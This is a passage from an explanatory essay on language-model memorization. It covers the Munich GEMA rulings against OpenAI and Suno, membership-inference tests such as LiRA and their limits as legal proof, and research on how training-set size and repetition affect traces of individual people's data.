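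GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were, what its chorus was, and whether it could also give the first verse. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chatbot did not search the web. Some of the questions went to custom versions of the chatbot, which were instructed that they were experts on lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

LG München I held that the outputs were enough to establish memorization. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data, so the judges only had to compare the originals with the outputs. The outputs contained changes, but the lyrics were clearly recognizable, and the judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex.

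OpenAI objected that users can provoke almost any output. Its example was a thirteen-part riddle, with clues such as another word for "without breath" and the result of six times six. Together, the answers formed two lines from each of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought this supported GEMA, because the riddle had to steer the model to every word, whereas GEMA had only asked for the lyrics.

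The court held that the lyrics memorized in the model were themselves copies in the legal sense. It compared them to an MP3 file, which also discards information, and to a type of JPEG file whose data is scattered. GEMA did not have to show where in the parameters a song was stored. The court also held OpenAI liable for the outputs, because simple questions had produced them.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend comparing the results with lyrics that the model has never seen, which the judges did not do. This hardly matters for a whole verse, but it could for a single line of a love song. The nine songs are also far from typical, because their lyrics are probably on a great many websites. According to the judgment, repetition is the suspected main cause of memorization. A text that a songwriter wrote once may be in the training data hundreds of times because others copied it.

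On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled in GEMA's favor against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. This case concerned the melodies and other musical features of six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". For each song, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style such as "Disco, late 70s", and submitted one recording.

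Suno argued that entering the full lyrics had provoked the outputs. LG München I rejected this because lyrics don't determine melody, harmony or tempo. Suno also argued that its model was too small to store the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant, since a model too small to store all of its training data could still store six songs. They refused to commission an expert report, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

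Another dispute concerned the number of attempts. GEMA had entered 338 prompts for the six songs, 176 of them for "Atemlos" and only four for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said it then selected the recording that showed each infringement most strikingly. The judges replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same.

That's correct for each attempt, but the chance of at least one success still grows with the number of attempts. Suno's software produces two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts give 352 recordings. A result with a 1% chance per recording would have a 97% chance of appearing at least once. With the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5", the chance would be about 8%. The selection doesn't undermine the finding that the model had memorized the songs, since the chance of reproducing a famous melody by accident is presumably far below 1%. But a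 single selected recording can't show how often ordinary users would get one like it.

The court prohibited Suno from copying the songs to train its model in the United States, storing them in the model in Germany, making them available to the public there by offering the model, and producing altered versions as output. It applied American law to the training and rejected fair use. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloads. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich court's view of memorization directly contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

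Neither Munich judgment was final at the end of July 2026. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, the OpenAI case was still under appeal on the day of the Suno ruling. It is before the Higher Regional Court of Munich under case number 6 U 3662/25 e.

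## Can anyone tell from a model whether one person's data was used?

In GEMA's case against OpenAI, nobody disputed that the song lyrics were in the training data. But most people don't know whether a developer trained on their posts or medical records, and they usually can't find out by extraction, because models reproduce only a small part of their training text. In membership inference, a statistical test for such cases, the tester uses the model's behavior on an item, usually its loss, to judge whether the item was in the training data. Researchers call items in the training data members and all others non-members.

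A person might use such a test to show that a developer trained on their posts, and a stranger might use it to learn that someone's record was in a dataset of cancer patients. A false positive does harm in both cases, because it leads people to accuse an innocent developer or to believe that someone who may be healthy has cancer.

### Comparing two explanations

As with extraction, a low loss proves little by itself, because the post may be predictable. It is evidence that the post was used only if it is lower than it would be had the model been trained without the post. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the post. A test rejects this hypothesis if the model's behavior would be very unlikely were it true.

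Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, on this basis. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers widely regard it as the best test for outsiders who can only query a model and who need false positives to be extremely rare. It has four steps:

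1. Train many reference models on random datasets similar to the target model's, half of them with the item and half without it.
2. Measure each reference model's loss on the item, or a similar score.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the item and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. Measure the target model's score on the item and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

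likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve ÷ height of the "without" curve

Suppose the reference models have an average loss of 2.9 on a blog post if they trained on it and 3.1 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The target model has a loss of 2.8. That is half a standard deviation below the first average and one and a half below the second, so the loss is 2.7 times as likely if the post was in the training data as if it was not. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

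The tester calls the post a member if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more members. If the two curves are accurate, no other test based on the same score finds more members at the same false positive rate. Differential privacy protects against all such tests by limiting how much the two groups of models can differ.

One version of LiRA takes less computation because it needs only reference models trained without the item. It checks how unusual the target model's score would be among those models' scores. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, this version found at most 20% fewer members than the full version at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

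### Why AUC is not enough for an accusation

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But an accusation concerns one particular item, and the accuser needs to know how many members the test finds when it hardly ever accuses wrongly. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the two measures are related like this:

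| AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.70 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

A test with a high AUC can therefore still miss most members. Real scores often don't follow bell curves, and then the AUC can be even more misleading. Carlini and colleagues tested an older method, which labels items with a low loss as members, on a model that classifies photos. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right about 60% of the time. But only 48% of the photos in the lowest 1% by loss were members, and the method found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA's overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.8%, but it found 8.4% of the members at that false positive rate.

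### Four thousand language models

Tests on large language models had mostly done little better than guessing when researchers compared texts used in training with similar texts that were not. These tests usually did not train reference models because of the cost, so it was unclear whether the tests were too weak or there was hardly anything to find. To settle this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on ordinary web text and used 128 reference models for each test. The models had the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and between 10 million and about a billion parameters.

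In the most realistic experiments, each model was trained on every text in its dataset only once. Larger models were trained on more text, with more than 20 billion tokens for the largest.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So a model contains some evidence of whether one person's data was used, but not much. When the researchers trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models were consistently easier to test. The researchers had expected similar results for all sizes and could not fully explain the differences.

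Training on the same text more than once made its use easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Another model reached 0.797 after ten passes. This fits a finding in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that LiRA's success depends strongly on how much higher a model's loss is on new data than on its training data. A hospital that trains a model for many passes on data from a few thousand patients should therefore not rely on results for language models trained on each text only once.

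Hayes and colleagues also found that for many individual texts, the chance that LiRA would classify them as members was close to 50%, and it varied so much between models that changing the order of the training data could reverse the result. Texts that came late in training were easier to detect, and longer texts often were too.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently called members, 713 were members. Half of all the texts in the experiment were members, so this is better than guessing but far too unreliable for an accusation. If only one text in a hundred had been a member, only about 2.4% of LiRA's positive results at the same threshold would have been right.

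The researchers could not extract any of the 713 texts. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it. A model can therefore retain a detectable trace of a text that nobody could realistically get it to reproduce.

### A coin flip for every document

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with one billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and intermediate versions of the model. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar origin, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's basic training, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents.

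The institute's own model had been trained on the same data in the same order, but without the inserted documents. The researchers could therefore compare nearly identical models trained with and without the documents, which an outsider can almost never do.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. Training on one document in a pair once made its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average, compared with the unused document. The difference was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, which is clear evidence that training on a document even once has a measurable effect.

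The AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. The effect varied so much between documents that many unused ones looked as if they had been used. Without this adjustment, more than 99% of positive results would be wrong if one candidate document in 500 had been used in training, and about 21% would be wrong if half had been.

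The results also depended on the type of text. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type, the simpler score found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full research papers. Each threshold was based on a few unused documents, so the percentages are rough. Still, most people's online writing is more like short posts than research papers, and the result for all documents together doesn't show how easy some of these posts are to detect.

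Repetition increased detection even more. The test identified 6% of research papers that the model had trained on once, 14% of those it had trained on twice, 41% of those it had trained on four times and 79% of those it had trained on eight times. Each percentage is based on only about 100 pairs. Someone whose text is on several websites may be much easier to detect than results for the average document suggest.

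The Cologne court accepted Meta's claim that a person's information would more or less fade during later training. In this experiment, documents inserted near the beginning of training kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. However, their initial effect was larger, because the training steps were larger then, and they ended up about as detectable as documents inserted much later. The further training that turns such a model into an assistant preserved 89% of the average effect.

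An outsider would do worse than the researchers. Without any reference model, the best method had an AUC of 0.566. Comparing the model with its published version from before this stage of training gave 0.603, and comparing it with a model trained on the same data in a different order gave 0.745. The last comparison requires the full training data and enough computing power to repeat this stage.

The experiment covers one fairly small model and only the last part of its basic training. Banaei and colleagues also inserted all the documents together, so part of the variation may come from the documents affecting each other.

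### Finding the most exposed people

A developer may want to know which people in a dataset are easiest to detect without training hundreds of reference models. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate this from a single trained model. For a simple linear model, their score is

exposure ≈ 2 × error² × leverage ÷ (1 − leverage)

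The error is the difference between the model's prediction for a person and the true value. Leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person's own data determines the model's prediction for them, and it is high for people with unusual characteristics. Each of the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data would have a leverage of about a quarter, however many adults the data included. The score is close to what the influence formula gives for the effect of a person's data on the prediction for that same person.

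For neural networks, the researchers applied the method only to the last layer, which makes it 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training 200 reference models. They tested it on eight combinations of data and model, including photos, blood cell images and house prices. They picked the 5% of items with the highest scores and checked how many of the 1% that LiRA rated most exposed were among them. Picking items at random would find 5% of that most exposed group. The method found 90% for the blood cells and 63% for one set of photos, but only 8% for one text classifier. It did better than picking the items with the highest loss in seven of the eight cases.

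These models were much smaller than today's chatbots. Like the influence formula, the score also underestimates the effect of the most unusual people's data. In a linear model, it gives only about 18% of the true effect for a person with a leverage of 0.9.

A developer who already has the data can use the score, for instance, to decide whom to test more thoroughly before calling a model anonymous. The score can't show an outsider whether a developer used someone's data, because it measures how exposed a person would be on average if the model were trained many times.

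### Can such a test prove anything in court?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference can't prove that the developer of a large commercial model used someone's data. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when the developer did not use the data. Researchers can measure how often this happens with their own models by training many of them without the data. Nobody outside the company can do the same for a commercial model, because its exact data and training procedure are secret and retraining would be far too expensive.

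People have therefore tried to estimate the false positive rate with other texts that the model can't have seen, such as texts published after its training data ends. These mention new events and names, so the model may predict them less well for reasons unrelated to membership. Das, Zhang and Tramèr had shown in an earlier paper that simple programs could separate the older texts from the newer ones in several standard benchmarks without using the model, and did so better than the published membership tests.

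Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but then the test applies only to texts from that short period. The developer may also have collected a website's content long before the official cutoff.

A third suggestion is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. To show how this could fail, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne, and that a developer removed all the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because the training data would include Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

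That would be a serious error in a copyright case but could matter less in a privacy case. If a model recognizes a woman's account of her illness only because newspapers quoted it, the developer still used personal data about her, even though it did not use her own page.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first uses a canary, a random string that the author hides in a page before anyone collects it. Suppose a blogger's software picks one of a million possible strings and puts it in the page's code, where no reader will see it. The blogger later measures the model's loss on all million strings. If the string had no effect on the training data, it is just one of a million equally likely choices, so

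chance that it is among the k lowest losses ≤ k ÷ 1,000,000

A rank among the lowest 10,000 would then happen by chance at most 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how the developer trained it. It fails if other people copy the string, so the string should be meaningless and invisible.

The second kind of proof is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is detectable even if only 5% of the training text carries it, but one person's writing is far less than 5% of the text used to train a large language model. The third is extraction, in which the model completes a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt, which practically rules out coincidence.

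A canary is the most practical of these for someone who has a website, but it has to be in place before the developer collects the page. It doesn't help people when others write about them, and a developer who strips hidden code from pages can remove the string without noticing it. Training on the string only once may also leave too weak a trace to detect. Putting the same string on every page would probably help, since repeated papers were much easier to detect in OLMo 2.

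Later work has tried to make the tests more reliable. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes identifying a set of training items while limiting the share of wrong ones. Banaei and colleagues used a similar limit, and their results show that few members may be identified this way. When half of the candidates were members and about 5% of the named documents were allowed to be wrong, their better score identified only 54 of the 4,832 members. When 5% or fewer of the candidates were members, it identified practically none.

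Their experiment also shows that the objection applies more to some models than to others. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain part of OLMo 2 without a given document, because everything needed is public. For a closed model, it is simpler for a court or authority that can order disclosure to have the developer search its training data for the person's name and texts. A statistical test is most useful when the developer no longer has the data or nobody can make it search.

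### From one document to one person

The results so far mostly concern single documents, but a person may have written hundreds. Even if each one provides very weak evidence, the evidence can add up. Suppose the test scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to d = 0.18, which means the curves almost coincide. Averaging the scores of m independent documents leaves the distance between the two averages unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √m. The curves are then d × √m standard deviations apart:

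| Documents | Distance between the curves | AUC | People found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 1.26 | 0.81 | 14% |
| 500 | 3.97 | 0.998 | 95% |

A developer could truthfully report that a test of single posts is barely better than guessing, even though the same test would almost always be right when applied to all of someone's 500 posts.

This calculation requires independent documents, and one person's posts are not independent. Someone who always writes about the same village or the same illness may get a high score on every post because the model has learned about the subject from other people. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two posts by the same person, m posts are worth only

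m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 500 posts are worth 19, and the AUC is 0.71 instead of 0.998. Even an unlimited number of posts would not raise it noticeably further.

Fair comparison texts are just as hard to get. Ideally they would come from the same person, cover the same subjects and date from the same time, but the developer must not have used them. Private notes differ in style from public posts, and new posts mention new events.

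Banaei and colleagues measured how much error an unfair comparison can cause. Most of the text they had inserted came from research papers, and the model also got better at predicting other research papers that it hadn't been trained on. This side effect was almost twice as large as the additional effect of training on a paper itself. When the researchers tested 13 unused papers against StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, and testing more papers would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

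Pooling documents works well when the comparisons are fair. In the same experiment, the AUC rose from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for ten and 0.990 for twenty. The bell-curve formula predicts 0.99 for ten, so real scores don't fully fit its assumptions. An 80% chance of detecting the use of a collection, with a 5% false positive rate, required 13 matched pairs, or 87 when the only reference was the published earlier version of the model.

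*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) tested collections of text without training any reference models. It used Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had set aside a random part of the data, which provided fair comparison texts. The study combined ten signals, such as loss, into a score for each piece of text, then compared the scores of a whole collection with those of texts the model had not seen.

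| AUC for | Research papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| One document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

Hacker News is a discussion site, so it probably comes closest to what ordinary people post, but its result for 500 documents is also the least certain (±0.34). For research papers, detection was barely better than guessing when collections contained a few dozen documents. Puerto and colleagues give an average document length of 14,000 tokens, so 500 documents contain about seven million tokens, or roughly seventy novels. Each collection was also a random mix of documents by many authors, which makes the documents more independent of each other than one person's would be.

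All these tests need the probabilities that a model gives to each token, but users of many chatbots see only the text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe a test using only generated text in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. They give a model the beginning of a document, have it write many continuations and measure how much these overlap with the rest of the document. They found newer models such as GPT-4o harder to test than older ones. Some of their benchmarks compare older Wikipedia articles with newer ones, and they acknowledge that this can distort the results.

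*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) also uses only generated text, but it tests whether the training data contained information about a particular person, whoever wrote it. Zhu and Yang prompt the model with the person's name and a few clues, using five questioning techniques borrowed from police interviews. A program then uses the similarity of the answers to predict whether the training data included information about that person. The AUC was as high as 0.97, far above typical results for single documents.

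This test fits the concerns of data protection law better than a test of one document, because it covers what relatives, newspapers and strangers have written about a person. But its theory assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone who was not in its training data, and models can sometimes infer them from a name or a common pattern. The share of people the test identified at a false positive rate of 1% also varied between models, so the high AUC does not show that the test could support an accusation that a particular person's data was used.

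## Does a person's trace fade as training sets grow?

A language model keeps only a faint trace of most texts it trains on once. A developer could argue that even this trace disappears as training sets grow, because the model has to divide a fixed number of parameters among more data. This argument works well for the average text, but whether it holds for a particular person depends on how much similar data other people supply and how often the same information reappears.

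### How much room does a model have?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage capacity of small language models by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore contained exactly 11 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and a string contained 704. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. For each string, the researchers calculated

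stored bits = bits needed to write down the string without the model − bits needed with its help

The second number is the model's loss on the string, converted to bits. Writing down the string still takes all 704 bits if the model has stored nothing, and almost none if the model has stored it perfectly.

As the researchers added strings, the total information stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Beyond that point, increasing the number of strings tenfold cut the storage for each to a tenth.

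If the same figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. An even split over 15 trillion training tokens gives

8 billion × 3.6 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token

If a person wrote 100,000 tokens, their share would be 192 bits, or 24 bytes, enough for 24 letters of plain text. At a loss of about 2 nats per token, a novel of that length contains roughly 290,000 bits, so the model would store about 1/1,500 of that information.

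Other estimates of capacity are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels, in which models stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the person's share would be 5 bytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Li, based on made-up facts, which would make the share 13 bytes. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity test had only about 20 million parameters, and their models were trained on every string at least 250 times, whereas a large language model is trained on much of its text only once. So 24 bytes is probably too high for the average person.

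Even so, 24 bytes, or 192 bits, could hold five ten-digit phone numbers at 33 bits each, not counting the bits needed to connect them to a name. More importantly, capacity limits only the total amount stored, so a model could store one person's text in full and almost nothing of most other people's. Storing the entire novel would take about a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity.

### Unusual text gets more of the room

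Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text. A model can partly predict such text without having stored it, so they counted only the bits that the trained model saved beyond what a reference model could predict. As they added text, the total amount that the models stored about particular texts rose until the models were full and then fell. According to the researchers, a model that can no longer store every text separately has to use its parameters for patterns that many texts share.

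Training on more data made the average text harder to detect. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about nine times as much data reduced the score of a simple membership test from 96% to 55%, where 50% is guessing. The researchers predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for such a test to work on the average text.

But the models did not memorize all texts equally. The researchers trained a 20-million-parameter model on more deduplicated English text than it could store. It memorized texts with rare words the most. The text with the rarest words was a Japanese sentence about a hostel, which had ended up in the English data. It was the third most memorized text, and the model could reproduce all of it from the first token. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized texts contained other languages.

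A Japanese sentence is unusual only because the rest of the data is in English. Adding more Japanese text would make it less unusual, but adding more English text would not. The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data were unusual in the same way.

### Why an accurate model memorizes rare examples

Uneven storage may even be necessary for high accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this argument for classifiers, models that assign each example to a class, such as "bird" or "plane". It uses a precise definition of memorization:

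memorization of z = probability of classifying z correctly after training with z − probability after training without z

Suppose 95% of models trained on a photo of a rare bird classify it correctly, compared with only 20% of models trained without it. The photo's memorization score is the difference, 0.75. A typical photo scores close to zero, because models can learn to classify it from the other photos.

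For language models, researchers use the loss instead and average over many random training sets. Meeus and colleagues write this counterfactual memorization as

counterfactual memorization of z = average loss on z of models trained without z − average loss on z of models trained with z

This differs from the leave-one-out effect on general performance because it measures how well the models predict z itself, not new text.

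Feldman's argument has five steps:

1. Data contains many kinds of examples. A few kinds are common, but a great many are rare. Photos of birds, for instance, show many species in different poses and surroundings.
2. A model can't reliably classify a kind it has never seen, but a single example helps it with others of the same kind.
3. In a training set of n examples, many kinds occur exactly once.
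4. Some of these kinds are so rare that they will practically never come up again, and memorizing them is useless. Others make up about one in n of all cases, so memorizing them will improve accuracy.
5. From a single example, nobody can tell whether its kind will come up again.

The most accurate learner therefore has to memorize all the examples that are the only one of their kind, including the useless ones. Feldman also calculated the cost of not doing so:

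extra error ≥ τ × number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong

Here τ is how common a kind is likely to be if it occurred exactly once in the training data. If α is the frequency of a kind, and the averages run over the possible frequencies, then

τ = average of α² × (1 − α)^(n−1) ÷ average of α × (1 − α)^(n−1)

Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ is 0.47 ÷ 50,000. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't memorize these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

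A model that failed to memorize one of these examples would make only about one more error in 100,000 predictions. One person's data can therefore have a negligible effect on a model's performance even though the most accurate model memorizes it.

### Does more data end the need to memorize?

That depends on whether the new data brings new kinds of examples. The same assumptions about frequencies give these numbers for larger training sets:

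| Training examples | Kinds | Kinds that occur once | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 8,500 | 17% |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 12,000 | 2.4% |
| 5 million | 50,000 | about 7 | almost 0% |
| 50 million | 50 million | 6.5 million | 13% |

If the number of kinds of examples stays the same, a hundred times as much data nearly eliminates the need to memorize. If the number of kinds grows along with the data, the share of examples seen only once falls only slightly, so their number grows enormously. Text about people probably lies in between. Much of what people write resembles what others have written, but each new person brings a new combination of name, address and life story.

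The argument concerns the labels of examples, such as whether a photo shows a bird, and not their full content, so it doesn't show that a chatbot has to memorize addresses. Feldman mentions later work that extends the result to entire examples for some kinds of data. The argument also assumes that the developer wants close to the best possible accuracy and that the labels are mostly right. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how well such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets.

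In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on three collections of images. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the images, to calculate memorization scores. In ImageNet, which has more than a million photos, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

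The researchers then looked for training images that made a model at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. In ImageNet, 1,298 of the 50,000 test images had exactly one such training image. In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes, 774 of the 10,000 test images did. Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the test images they affected from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it due to errors on those test images.

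In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only 31 of the 10,000 test images depended on a single training image. Handwritten digits vary little and each class has many examples, so most digits have many others like them. ImageNet is much larger but also much more varied, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much it reduces the influence of a single example.

Some of these results reflect how people collected the photos. When one image had a very strong effect on another, the two were usually near-duplicates or came from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those were between unrelated photos of similar things. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes the first test of the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey includes work on language in the evidence for it.

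A model's design also affects how much it memorizes about unusual examples. Batch normalization is a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026), image classifiers with batch normalization memorized outliers faster and more strongly, and LiRA was better at detecting their training data. These outliers were images deliberately given wrong labels or taken from other datasets, so the results may not apply equally to real patients with rare conditions.

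### Texts inserted into a growing corpus

Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested dilution directly in language models in *Hubble* (2025). They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each combination twice, once on the web text alone and once with thousands of additional passages mixed in. The passages included book excerpts, test questions, chats, and biographies of invented people that gave details such as birthplace, email address and occupation.

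The researchers chose at random how many times to insert each passage (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), after removing matching documents from the rest of the data. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not noticeably change the models' performance on general benchmarks.

With the same number of copies of a question, the model with eight billion parameters memorized less on nearly all tasks when its corpus was five times as large. With the smaller corpus, even a single copy made the answers more accurate on three of the test sets. The results don't show a general rate of dilution, such as five times as much data leaving exactly a fifth of the trace.

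With 500 billion tokens, a biography that a model had seen once was very hard to detect. The table shows the AUC of a simple membership test based on the loss, for models trained on the larger corpus:

| Copies of the biography | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion, never trained on the biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.499 |
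| 16 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 |

The last column is a control, and its values differ from 0.5 only by chance. In the one-copy group of excerpts from little-known books, the control scored 0.522 and the model trained on the excerpts scored 0.539. So one copy made little or no measurable difference to the result of this test. Better tests might still detect an effect, as Banaei and colleagues did by comparing nearly identical models trained with and without the documents.

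These results support part of what the Cologne court assumed, namely that information occurring only once gets lost in the mass of data. But 16 copies of a biography were enough to make it easy to detect, even though together they were a tiny part of 500 billion tokens.

### What else strengthens or weakens a trace

A trace becomes detectable at fewer copies than a model needs to reproduce the text. When the larger model was trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage clearly lowered the model's loss on it, but the model began to reproduce such passages exactly only at around 16 copies. Extracting a detail about a person is also easier for someone who already knows other details. With 16 copies of a biography in the same corpus, the model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained enough of the rest, but it did much worse when given only the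 name.

The kind of information also mattered. The models could often supply an email address from the name alone, but they could complete a long random identification number only when given the rest of the biography. Chats revealed a little about people even though the training data never described them directly. Given a description of someone's personality and ten usernames, the larger model picked the right username in up to 34% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

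Larger models memorized more from the same number of copies, which works against dilution when developers increase model size and data together. If a model's capacity, as estimated by Morris and colleagues, were split evenly across its training tokens, the person with 100,000 tokens would get 24 bytes in a model with 8 billion parameters and 210 bytes in one with 70 billion trained on the same data. If the model and its training set both grow tenfold, the average share per token stays the same.

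When the passages appeared in training had an equally clear effect. Wei and colleagues trained more one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the passages at different stages. When they inserted them in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorization, even of passages inserted 256 times. When they inserted them in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained with the same copies spread over the whole run.

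This supports Meta's claim in Cologne that information fades when later training leaves it out. But the 75 billion tokens that followed the first quarter never repeated the passages. In ordinary training, developers mix data randomly, so copies of the same information tend to appear until the end. Banaei and colleagues could still detect documents from early in their experiment, perhaps because their comparison picked up weaker traces.

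The researchers recommend placing sensitive data early in training. A developer can do this with a collection of court records, for example, but not with a remark about someone's illness that nobody has identified as sensitive.

### Near-duplicates hide the trace

Repetition makes information easier to recover, but it can also make each copy look unimportant. Suppose a model's loss on a fact about someone starts 6 above its lowest possible value, and each web page that states the fact halves this gap. After five pages, the gap is about 0.19. Removing any one page raises it to only 0.38, while removing all five raises it to 6. The effects of removing each page separately add up to less than a sixth of the effect of removing all five together.

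Meeus and colleagues made near-duplicates of records by replacing one token in the answer. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record about nine times as much as training on the next most helpful record did. The ratio was only 1.3 for records with near-duplicates, even though their answers were far easier to extract.

This also happens with naturally occurring data. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, Meeus and colleagues found an image with a near-identical twin. Training on the image lowered the model's loss on that image by 0.6680, and training on the twin lowered it by 0.6681. Removing only the original from the training data would therefore leave the twin, which has almost the same effect.

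Reworded versions can have this effect too. According to Meeus and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues found that near-duplicates make a record easier to detect with membership inference. Shilov and colleagues call memorization across similar texts "mosaic memory". *Hubble* trained some models on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name, the larger model picked out the right details more reliably after training on many paraphrases than after training on as many identical copies. With almost the whole biography in the prompt, its accuracy was 89% after training on paraphrases and 100% after training on identical copies.

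Removing exact duplicates from the training data is useful, but it doesn't protect someone whom many people have described in their own words. For such a person, a single contribution would have to include every text that states the same information, whoever wrote it.

### When the copies grow with the corpus

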